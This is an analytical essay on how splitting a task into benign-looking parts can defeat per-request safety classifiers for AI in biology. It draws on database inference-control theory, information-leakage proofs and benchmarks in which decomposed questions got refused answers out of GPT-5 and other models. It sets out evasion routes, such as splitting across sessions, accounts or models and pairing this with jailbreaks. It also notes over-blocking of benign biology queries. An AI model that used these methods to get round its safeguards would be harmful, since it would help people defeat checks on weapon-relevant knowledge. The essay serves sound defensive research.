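# Task splitting and the limits of capability tiers for AI in biology

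## What is a capability-level partition, and how can splitting a task defeat it?

A capability-level partition is a rule that sets which of an AI system's capabilities are unlocked or locked for each tier of users. A tier is a group of users with the same unlocked capabilities. In biology there are usually two tiers. Members of the public can ask about their blood tests or homework, while vetted researchers can also get help with professional laboratory science, some of which could contribute to a weapon. Both groups may use the same model with different safeguards.

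Developers draw these lines because much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Some vaccines and medicines, for example, start from dangerous material. The wording of a dual-use request often doesn't reveal its purpose, and a person with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research. So developers have to go by the task requested and who is requesting it.

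The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue from an industry body of AI developers, describes tools for separating the tiers. One is refusal training, which changes the model itself. Developers collect requests that the model should decline, train it to imitate good responses to them, and then train it further on people's preferences between answers. This changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can undo it. Refusal training is also an awkward way to treat two tiers differently, because the trained behavior is present wherever the model is used.

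A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model, that reads requests and answers and scores how likely they are to contain something on the locked side. If the score is high enough, the service blocks the exchange. This separation makes tiers practical because a company can run a strict classifier for the public and a looser one for vetted users. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks and user-dependent access to capabilities as experimental or proposed. By the autumn of 2026, at least one large developer was using both.

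### The partition around Claude Fable 5

That developer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small vetted group. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended the restrictions to most of biology and chemistry because it was no longer certain that the narrow version was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking uplift (the added success a person gains from using an AI system rather than the other means available to them), and its models had become better at real scientific work.

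Classifiers check each request a user sends. If none of them fires, Fable answers. If one fires, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user sees a notice saying so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the difficulty of testing the model, explained that at launch, a prompt the classifiers flagged never reached Fable 5. The classifiers also check the output, so they can block an answer partway through. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. Developers using the model's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves; otherwise, a flagged request gets no answer.

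According to Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results, not only the latest message. Also according to the page, Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards by charging for requests that the biology classifier stops before any output.

A lock this broad blocks many harmless questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that benign requests had tripped the safeguards and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company had knowingly launched with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The same post announced a new classifier. Staff had rewritten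 its "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from locked content, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed locked, as did a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but close to the line.

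Anthropic has revised the model twice since then.

| 2026 | Model | Biology for general users | Who answers locked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Most biology and chemistry locked | Opus 4.8 |
| August | Fable 5, new classifier | Health, clinical and educational questions largely open; virology, toxicology and molecular design locked | Opus 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Same safeguards; life-science research and development locked | Opus 5 |
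| November | Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1; most biology research tasks locked | Opus 5 |

The November figure comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reported Anthropic's own early tests. If the two cuts compound, roughly 9% of the launch-era biology blocks remain (0.15 × 0.6). This estimate is loose because Anthropic has used the 85% for two different quantities. In August it described a fall in biology fallbacks generally, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign elementary biology and medical questions. Under the second description, a working virologist would have noticed little change.

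Ordinary users now have access to considerably more than they did in June, mostly on topics that matter to doctors, patients and students, but professional research is still closed to them. Researchers can now apply for the vetted tier, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as open to life scientists through a verification programme.

These percentages count only blocks and leave out misses, meaning locked requests that got through. On misses, Anthropic said in August only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That is somewhat reassuring, but it applies to requests taken one at a time.

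### Parts A, B and C

Suppose a locked task needs three parts, A, B and C. Each part has ordinary uses, and the rule unlocks each one. A user who asks for the whole task gets a fallback, but one who asks for A, B and C separately gets three good answers and can combine them.

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts and requesting them separately. Aggregation means combining the separate answers into a result that none of them contains alone. The parts A, B and C form a completing set, which means that together they are enough for the locked task, but would not be if any one were removed. A task can have more than one completing set. If another part, D, does the same job as A, then D, B and C also form a completing set.

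The classifier in this example labelled A correctly, because nearly everyone who asks for A wants only A. But the partition labels each request separately, and any harm comes only from the requests in combination.

Locking A as well, the obvious fix, would also block legitimate requests. Suppose a thousand people a month ask for A and one of them is after the locked task. Locking A would stop that person but cause 999 false blocks (refusals or restrictions that hit legitimate requests). If D can stand in for A, it wouldn't stop that person either.

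Fable 5's crude block on nearly all of biology was hard on legitimate users, but it also made tasks hard to split, because most of the parts were blocked too. Each narrowing of the block allows more requests, and any of these could be part of a dangerous task. The August change probably added little risk of this kind, since questions about symptoms and school biology seem unlikely to supply the missing pieces of a professional research project. Narrowing the block further, to allow research requests, could add more. The safety margin may prevent some task splitting, even though it looks wasteful when judged only by false blocks. Whether it does depends on where the parts of dangerous tasks lie, which can't be determined by counting blocks.

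The Frontier Model Forum listed task splitting among the limitations of automated filters. It warned that people may bypass the filters by separating a malicious prompt into benign-looking substeps or by distributing it over several accounts. The Forum gave no success rate, so its warning is evidence that the industry takes the possibility seriously, but not that the method works.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

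Decomposition differs from a jailbreak, which uses a trick of presentation to get a restricted request past a safeguard that should catch it. With decomposition, the rule permits every answer the model gives.

The term "jailbreaking" is not used consistently. Anthropic's launch announcement at one point applies it to any attempt to bypass the safeguards, which would include decomposition. But when Anthropic explains in the same document why it will keep customers' data for 30 days, it lists "new jailbreaks and attacks that operate across many requests" as separate items. The narrower sense, which excludes decomposition, is more useful because the two failures call for different remedies. A developer who finds a jailbreak can add it to the classifier's training data, and if the retraining works, legitimate users lose nothing. This remedy isn't available for a decomposition, because the developer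 meant to allow each of the requests A, B and C and so has no bad request to add.

A good record against jailbreaks is therefore only limited evidence about decomposition. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of request, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. These tests measured how well the classifiers withstood attempts to bypass them, and were not designed to measure whether permitted answers in biology can be combined into a restricted one.

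A person can also combine the two methods. If C is locked but A and B are not, someone who has split the task needs a jailbreak only for C. A partition that leaves some parts unlocked therefore relies more on the remaining locks.

### Three ways to spread the parts

The simplest way to split a task is over time, across turns of one conversation or across separate sessions. How far this helps depends on whether the safeguard is stateless, checking only the current request, or stateful, also using earlier requests and answers. Fable's classifiers are stateful within a conversation because they check everything the model reads, including earlier turns. The Anthropic help page warns that a user who switches back to Fable after a fallback may trigger another, because the original request is still part of the conversation. In a new session with no saved memory, the model no longer reads the earlier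 parts, so only a system that works from stored records could connect them. Anthropic has such a system, and its 30-day retention rule exists partly for this purpose. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on the November models monitor usage across multiple requests to detect patterns of misuse.

Parts of a task can also go to different accounts. One company may then hold all the records but be unable to use them, because nobody knows that they belong together. The company needs linkage, the ability to tell that several requests come from the same person or group. Anthropic says that distillers, who collect a model's answers to train a rival model, often use thousands of fake accounts. Distillation is also a kind of aggregation, because no single answer contains the capability the distiller wants. This does not show that anyone has assembled a dangerous biological task in the same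 way. A distiller needs a huge number of answers, while a person splitting a task might need only a few, which would take fewer accounts and leave less evidence to link them.

The third way is to split the task across models. A company can monitor only its own service, and the missing part may come from a competitor's model or from one that people can download and run on their own machines. A mild version of this exists inside the Fable partition, where Opus 5 answers the locked requests, subject to its own safeguards, so an ordinary user already draws on two models. Anthropic can see both halves in that case, and it chose Opus 5 because that model can give a malicious user less help. The design therefore depends on Opus 5's answers being too weak to complete a harmful task, even when combined with strong answers on the unlocked parts. That may well be true, but testing each model by itself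 would not establish what the two can do together.

### What the partition's worth depends on

None of this makes a partition worthless. Whether splitting defeats it in practice turns on facts about the task, the person and the service.

Splitting a task defeats the partition only if the unlocked parts suffice for the whole task. In the abstract example they do by definition. In a laboratory, three correct written answers may still leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Splitting can also hide mismatches between the parts. A model given only B cannot detect that B is incompatible with the version of A it gave last week, which an assistant given the whole aim would have caught. If the parts fall short for either reason, the partition holds, but this may have nothing to do with the quality of the classifier.

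To combine the answers, a person has to know that the task divides into A, B and C before asking for any of them, and has to recognise a wrong answer. A novice may not manage that, and an expert who can needed less help to begin with. A partition could therefore stop most of the people who might try but fail to stop the few who are most capable. That would be worrying, because well-resourced groups were one of Anthropic's two reasons for the broad lock, though it would still be much better than having no partition.

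The last question is whether anyone can see the whole task. The classifier has access to all of it if the parts are in one conversation. If they are split across sessions, the company can still see the whole, provided it keeps records and looks at them. If the user works through unlinked accounts, the company holds every part but cannot tell that they belong together. No single company holds them all if they are spread across several companies' models.

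## Why can a rule that judges each answer alone leak what it protects?

Computer scientists met this problem in databases long before chatbots. A census office or a hospital wants to publish totals about groups of people while keeping each person's record secret. But every total contains some information about the records behind it, and someone who collects enough totals may be able to work out one person's record. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning called the safeguards against this inference controls and distinguished them from two more familiar kinds. Access controls govern who may read which data, and flow controls govern where the data may go afterwards. Inference control is harder because it must stop people from deducing a secret from answers that the system was right to give them.

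A classifier that checks AI requests one at a time works like an access control. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton judged access controls unsuitable for the inference problem because they keep no record of the information already given out.

### Two permitted totals

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, invented a college with twelve employees. Its database reports how many people fit a description and what they earn in total. To protect individuals, it refuses any question whose description fits fewer than two people or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, anyone could subtract the total for eleven people from the total for twelve.)

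Suppose a questioner knows that Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors. A question about the pay of female computer science professors covers one person, so the database refuses it. It answers these two:

| Question | People covered | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Both answers obey the rule and neither contains the secret. The second total isn't even about her.

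A tracker is a description that makes this kind of subtraction possible. The one above works only for Dodd, but Denning and her co-authors showed that a single "general tracker" can reveal every record in a database. If the smallest permitted group has k people and the database has n, any description that fits between 2k and n − 2k people works as a general tracker. Here the range is four to eight people, and "male" fits seven. The questioner asks for the total pay of the men plus any female computer science professor ($119,000), then of the women plus any female computer science professor ($90,000). Together these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 again leaves Dodd's pay of $15,000.

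Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. General trackers can exist until k passes a quarter of the database, and a method using a pair of descriptions works up to a third. Above a third, trackers for particular people usually still exist, and the database rejects so many questions that it has lost most of its value.

Trackers are also common. A database has a general tracker if it has at least 4k records and the people in it fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Such variety among the records also makes a database worth consulting. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep complete secrecy while giving exact statistics about arbitrary groups, so the operator has to relax one of the two requirements.

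Not all of this carries over to AI. Anyone can subtract $75,000 from $90,000, but combining the answers to A, B and C may take real expertise. The proofs also rely on exact sums, and nobody has shown that biology has a comparable structure. The failure does carry over. The database checked the size of the group in each question, but not what two questions would reveal together.

### What a refusal gives away

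An obvious fix is query auditing, which checks each new question against a record of earlier ones. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which finds a breach after it happens, from online auditing, which refuses the question that would cause one. An online auditor would give out the total for all the women, then refuse to give the total for all the women except Dodd.

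According to Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, checking the history of questions can take an infeasible amount of computation, and if questions can take sufficiently rich forms, there may be no procedure at all for deciding whether two of them together cause a breach. People question a chatbot in ordinary language, which is about as rich a form as there is, so an auditor would have to rely on judgement and would sometimes be wrong.

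Refusals can also leak information. Shmatikov gives an example he credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor refuses a query only if the answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and is refused. If the largest were 7, the answer wouldn't show the user which number was 7 or what the other two were. The answer would reveal a number only if the largest were 5, because then all three must be 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers.

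In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a way round this. As Shmatikov describes it, the auditor decides whether to answer using only the questions and past answers, not the secret data. The user could have made the same decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a presentation about systems that track what an attacker believes, proposes a similar remedy. Its system refuses if an answer would cross the safety threshold for any possible secret, not just the real one.

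An AI developer would probably struggle to copy this. Suppose a stateful safeguard answers A and B, then refuses C, which it normally allows. The user learns that A, B and C belong together. The safeguard could avoid revealing this only if it based its decision on information the user already had, but it has to rely on information about which combinations are dangerous, which is part of what it protects.

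A broad lock reveals less about what it protects. Under Fable 5's original lock, users could infer little more from a block than that their question was about biology. The safety margin has a similar effect, since a blocked request may only have been close to what the classifier is meant to stop. A more precise classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, which helps honest users but makes each remaining refusal more informative.

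### A budget that each answer spends

Differential privacy gives up exact answers. The database adds random noise to each one, enough that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" has to be:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. At ε = 0.1, including Dodd's record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely.

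The privacy losses add up. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1, which means that one record can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most about 2.7. The operator can set a total budget, subtract each answer's ε from it and stop answering when it runs out. Repeating a question to average away the noise uses as much of the budget as asking a new one. The losses can be added because the guarantee for each answer holds whatever else the questioner knows, including earlier answers. Some form of budget is unavoidable, because overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any method, a result that Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

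In a small database, the noise can be larger than the true answer. If the college caps salaries at $25,000 and uses the standard method of adding noise, an answer at ε = 0.1 will typically be wrong by about $250,000, on a true total of $90,000. For a million employees with similar pay, the same error would be about 0.002% of a $16 billion payroll. Differential privacy therefore suits large populations, and NIST, the US standards agency, says the Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed it successfully.

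Differential privacy itself wouldn't work as a way for an AI developer to give each user a budget for biology. It hides whether a particular person's record is in the data and deliberately lets general facts through. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical database from which people learn that smoking causes cancer. This may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but on their definition it doesn't breach the smoker's privacy, since the study would have found the same without that person. A biology partition has to protect the general facts and methods that differential privacy lets through.

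Adding noise to the answers is also a poor fit, because a slightly wrong laboratory instruction could ruin an honest researcher's experiment or hurt somebody, whereas a payroll total that is off by 0.002% is still useful.

Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, noted that a database must be useful to the same people who might attack it, whereas an encrypted message must be useless to an eavesdropper. An AI model, like a database, must be useful to its potential attackers.

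### Learning instead of extracting

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. The first, a security adversary, wants the model to produce a text from a forbidden set, and either succeeds or fails. The model is secure if no request ever yields such a text. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind, including those that escalate over many turns, because they end in a forbidden output that a filter could in principle catch.

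An inferential adversary starts with some belief about the answer to a forbidden question, asks the model other questions, and succeeds to the extent that their belief in the right answer rises. None of the replies has to be forbidden. A model can therefore be perfectly secure against a security adversary, who tries to get a forbidden reply, and still let an inferential adversary learn the full answer.

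Decomposition is the inferential adversary's method. To measure how well it works, Glukhov and colleagues needed a score that covers several answers together, both for their theory and for an experiment in which split questions leaked more than a standard jailbreak. They call it impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the adversary's belief in the correct forbidden answer at the start, p_after is that belief after all the replies, and ln is the natural logarithm.

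| Belief before | Belief after | ln(after / before) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

In the top two rows, the belief grows ninefold, so the logarithm alone gives both the same score. But a person at 0.9 has very probably got the answer, while a person at 0.009 would still be wrong more than 99 times in 100. Multiplying by p_after makes the first person's score a hundred times larger. Without this weighting, a developer might spend as much effort on preventing a slight improvement in a guess that is almost certainly wrong as on stopping someone from finding the answer.

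The weighting is also open to dispute. In the bottom two rows, both people gain about ten percentage points, yet the novice who ends at 0.1 scores four times as high as the expert who moves from 0.8 to 0.9. That is reasonable for measuring how much each person learned from the model, but the expert's last bit of confirmation may matter more for predicting harm, because the expert is the one who might act on it.

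### Leaks that no single answer contains

The measure can quantify how answers that are harmless one by one add up to a breach. For example, someone could hide one digit of a padlock code by picking a random digit A, then choosing a digit B so that the last digit of A + B is the code digit. A person who knows only A still has ten equally likely possibilities, so their belief in the right digit stays at 0.1 and the leakage is 0.1 × ln 1 = 0. The same is true for B alone. For a person who knows both, the belief rises from 0.1 to 1, and the leakage is ln 10, or about 2.30.

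A rule that permitted no leakage at all from any single answer would pass both A and B.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each answer leaks at most ε on average (ε is now a limit on leakage, not the privacy parameter above), then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. With the padlock, kε is zero and the whole leak comes from the extra term. Glukhov and colleagues note that this term vanishes under certain conditions, for example if every answer is a fixed function of the forbidden answer. The limits then add up, as they do in differential privacy.

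The padlock does not meet that condition because A and B also depend on a random digit. Parts of a laboratory task probably don't meet it either, since the answer to A may reveal almost nothing about the finished task until someone combines it with the answers to B and C. If so, a developer cannot get a safe total by setting a small limit for each answer and multiplying it by the number of answers.

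### Information censorship and its price

Glukhov and colleagues define information censorship as a guarantee that expected leakage stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee must hold for every set of k questions the adversary might ask and every starting belief in a specified collection. It restricts only what the adversary learns about forbidden answers, so it still holds if the replies leave the adversary confident in a wrong answer.

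To show that such a guarantee is possible, they borrow randomised response, a survey technique in which chance helps to decide what a respondent says, so that no single reply gives the person away. In their version, the model's real answer goes out with probability t, and otherwise the user gets something empty. The formula for t is simple:

t = ε / (the most that one answer could leak on average), or 1 if that is smaller

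Suppose the worst answer could leak 1.98 and the limit is 0.2. Then t is about 0.10, and about nine in ten answers are empty. If the limit of 0.2 must cover ten questions, each gets 0.02 and t falls to about 0.01, even without the dependence term.

Under this mechanism, chance alone decides whether a reply comes back empty, so an empty reply reveals nothing as long as the service applies the same t to every request. But honest users get empty replies at the same rate. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, the service keeps exactly the fraction t of its usefulness, and no company could sell a research assistant that answers only one question in a hundred.

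The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it limits only an average, and a low average offers little protection when the answer only needs to leak once. At t = 0.10, an adversary who asks the worst question once has a 10% chance of getting the full answer. One who could ask it twenty times would have an 88% chance of getting it at least once.

Perhaps a cleverer mechanism could do better than random silence. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also prove a ceiling for every mechanism that limits the leakage from each answer to ε. Let U be what an honest user wants to know and F the answer to a forbidden question. Then:

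usefulness ≤ ε + H(U | F) + permitted learning

Usefulness means how much the honest user learns about U from a reply. H(U | F) is the uncertainty about U that remains for someone who already knows F. Permitted learning is whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question, including wrong ones.

The proof starts from the fact that what a user learns about U from a reply is at most what they learn about F plus what they learn about U beyond F. The part beyond F is at most H(U | F). The part about F consists of forbidden learning, which the mechanism limits to ε, and permitted learning. The inequality must hold for every forbidden question, so the one closest to the honest user's interest determines the upper limit.

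If a vaccine researcher needs the protected fact itself, H(U | F) is zero and the ceiling is close to ε, apart from any permitted learning. For a student asking about photosynthesis, H(U | F) is large, and the ceiling may be too high to matter. Glukhov and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, and it is where honest and harmful uses need the same knowledge. The theorem doesn't show that safety must make the system less useful to every user, or how much of biology both kinds of use need.

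### Do the assumptions hold for biology?

The theory assumes that the developer can list the forbidden questions and recognise their answers. This is easy for a multiple-choice test, where each question has one correct option, but much harder for biology outside a test. A developer can write down broad categories, as Anthropic did in its classifier's constitution, but the leakage formula requires particular questions and all the answers that would count as knowing them. Such a list would be incomplete, because some dangers are still undiscovered, and it would be dangerous to hold. Even a perfect list would leave out tacit knowledge. The assumption therefore fails for biology as a whole, though it may be good enough for a narrow area that specialists have already mapped.

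Limiting the number of questions is more realistic. A company can cap how many questions one account asks, and the cap holds as long as one person can't pose as several. But a completing set may have only a few parts, so the cap has to be low to do any good, and a low cap would also block honest researchers, who may ask hundreds of questions in a week.

The most serious problem is knowing what the questioner already believes. In an experiment where one AI model questions another, the researchers can read the questioner's belief off the probabilities it gives to each answer, but nobody can do this with a human stranger. The theory doesn't require the exact belief, because the guarantee covers a whole collection of possible prior beliefs. But someone has to choose the collection, and with tasks that can be split, neither a narrow nor a wide one works well.

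If the developer considers only people who start with none of the parts, A, B and C may each look harmless, as the padlock digits did. A limit on single answers then doesn't stop someone from combining them. But if the developer also considers someone who already has A and B, perhaps from a textbook or a competitor's model, C completes the task for that person and so leaks a great deal. The same reasoning applies to A and to B, so all three count as dangerous, and the mechanism has to withhold most answers about each of them from everyone. With the padlock, a limit of 0.1 would mean answering about 4% of requests for either digit.

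The wide collection is the realistic one, since people do arrive with some of the parts. A rule applied to each answer alone can then be safe only if each part it unlocks would barely help someone who already had all the others. Specialists could check this for a particular task without quantifying anyone's beliefs, but many ordinary and useful parts of biology would probably fail the check.

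## How often do split requests succeed in tests?

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on fifty dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked outright and about 50% when the questions were split into parts. A much weaker model with no safeguards could answer about 30% correctly by itself, so the increase does not by itself show that the safeguard collapsed.

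Tests like this one use an AI model, here called the helper, in place of the person with bad intentions. The helper doesn't refuse harmful requests, but it is usually weaker than the "guarded" model under attack, which does refuse them. The helper splits the harmful question into parts, sends them to the guarded model, and works out a final answer from the replies.

### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested their leakage measure on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They picked biology and chemistry questions that the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to filter all of the guarded model's inputs and outputs. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Each attack typically took six exchanges.

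| Helper | Subject | Leakage, split | Leakage, jailbreak | Filter flags per attack, split | Filter flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

For example, a helper that starts with four equally likely options scores 0.95 if it ends up 81% sure of the right one, and 0.43 if it ends up 55% sure. Splitting leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, though the chemistry difference with Mistral could easily be due to chance. Splitting also set off the filter much less often.

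The weak point of the 2024 experiment is its questions, which were off limits only because the researchers had added a filter. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two earlier Anthropic models, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. There is no reason to split a question that a model will answer whole, and splitting such questions lowered accuracy in Brown and colleagues' tests. The 2024 experiment therefore showed that split questions can get information past a filter, but it is weaker evidence about answers that developers actually withhold.

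### Fifty questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues built *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* to address this problem. They wanted questions that guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong, since an attacker who could get the answers from a weak model wouldn't need the guarded one. They also wanted capable models without safeguards to be able to answer the questions, because otherwise there might be no knowledge for the attacker to extract.

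They had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, and then filtered the results:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Generated | About 4,800 |
| Three capable models with few safeguards agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A guarded Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five tries, and near-duplicates are out | 50 |

The starting number of questions is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500. On either count, about 1% of the questions or fewer remained.

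About 95% of the questions that Claude refused failed the last filter, because weak models that anyone can download got them right at least twice in five tries. Guessing among four options would do that only about 37% of the time. So for many of these questions, Claude withheld an answer that was easy to get elsewhere.

On the remaining fifty questions, Brown and colleagues compared splitting with three single-turn jailbreaks and one that builds up over a conversation. Each attack could make up to twelve requests to the guarded model per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows two versions of splitting, an existing one and the researchers' own.

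| Guarded model | Direct question | Best single-turn jailbreak | Multi-turn jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 45.3 and 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 41.6 and 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 and 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 52.0 and 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 68.4 and 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 and 82.0 |
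| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 and 81.2 |

Splitting clearly beat every jailbreak on GPT-5, and its newer version also did so on o3. Splitting had a small lead on GPT-4o. On the two Claude models, the best jailbreak did about as well as splitting, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, jailbreaks did better. The paper's conclusion that splitting outperforms the best jailbreaks is therefore too broad. Compared with the multi-turn jailbreak alone, the newer version of splitting did better on five of the seven models.

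GPT-5 is the most important case here because it resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models. Jailbreaks reached at most 19% on it, while splitting reached 51%. This fits the earlier argument that resistance to jailbreaks is limited evidence of resistance to splitting, though one model is weak evidence for a general rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused direct questions almost as consistently as GPT-5, but a jailbreak worked on it as well as splitting did.

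When requests were split, GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%, so refusal training still stopped more than half. Brown and colleagues tried jailbreaking the refused parts as well, using a small open model and a separate set of 126 easier questions, but success rose only from 84% to 87%.

### How much the guarded model added

The jump from 1% to 51% exaggerates the uplift. A refusal scores zero, but a person who gets a refusal can still guess among the four options and get about 25% right. The weak helper, Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions and answered the parts itself. Out of fifty questions, a person would get about 12 or 13 right by guessing, about 15 with the helper alone and about 25 with GPT-5's answers to the parts. GPT-5 added about ten correct answers to what the helper achieved alone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about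 eight by the same calculation.

An attacker also doesn't have to use such a weak helper. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four stronger models whose weights anyone can download:

| Helper | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | About 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

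Qwen3 gained nothing from GPT-5. On its own, it could already answer nearly three-quarters of the questions, more than the weak helper answered with GPT-5's help. Llama gained 37 points, but it and Kimi started low partly because they refused some questions themselves. Some of their improvement may have come from getting past their own refusals rather than from anything they learned.

These results suggest that the harm from splitting depends on how far the guarded model is ahead of the alternatives. If it's only slightly ahead, the attacker gains little, but the safeguards weren't protecting much either. Splitting is more worrying when the guarded model can do professional research well beyond the ability of downloadable models. The fifty questions don't test that case, since a downloadable model could already answer most of them.

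### From multiple choice to a laboratory

The percentages probably overstate how often splitting would supply usable help, although nobody has measured by how much. The test questions are multiple-choice, so a helper can reach the right answer by ruling out the other options. Someone attempting a real task has to produce the answer without a list of options and know when they have it.

The answer key is another weakness. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if three capable models agreed on it, and one of the three, GPT-4.1, had written the questions. Models with similar training data can share a mistake, and an attacker who repeated it would be marked correct. Specialists could settle this by checking all fifty answers, which would be a modest amount of work.

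The selection also affects the comparison between models. Questions stayed in the set only if a Claude model refused them, so Claude's low scores on direct questions partly result from this filter. GPT-5 was not used in the filtering, so its score of 1.3% is more informative.

The test also has only fifty questions. Each is worth two percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap between splitting and the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not meaningful. The paper gives margins of about two points for most scores, but these don't account for chance in which questions made the final set. If the fifty questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 50% has a margin of about 14 points either way. GPT-5's rise under splitting is too large to be explained by this chance variation, but most of the smaller differences in the table could be.

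Some evidence suggests that the questions measure real knowledge of biology. Brown and colleagues ranked ten models by their benchmark scores and by their general ability on other biology tests, and the two rankings nearly matched (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). For the WMDP biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11. Outside researchers have to apply for access to the benchmark's fifty questions, which is sensible given their content but makes the results harder to check.

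These results don't measure success in a laboratory, because the benchmark doesn't test tacit knowledge or whether the answers would work together in practice. Brown and colleagues also call models like the helper cheap but imperfect stand-ins for non-experts. Trials with human novices show more directly what people can do.

### Models of 2026

Brown and colleagues' results stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The most detailed results for newer models are in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026). Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can operate software as well as answer questions. The tasks involve misusing office and computer systems, for example to commit financial crime or tamper with audit records, and none is biological. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part of a split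 task, so the agent had no memory of earlier parts. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check, and most checks inspected the resulting files or databases.

| Model | Whole task: refused | Whole task: completed | Split task: refused at least one part | Split task: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
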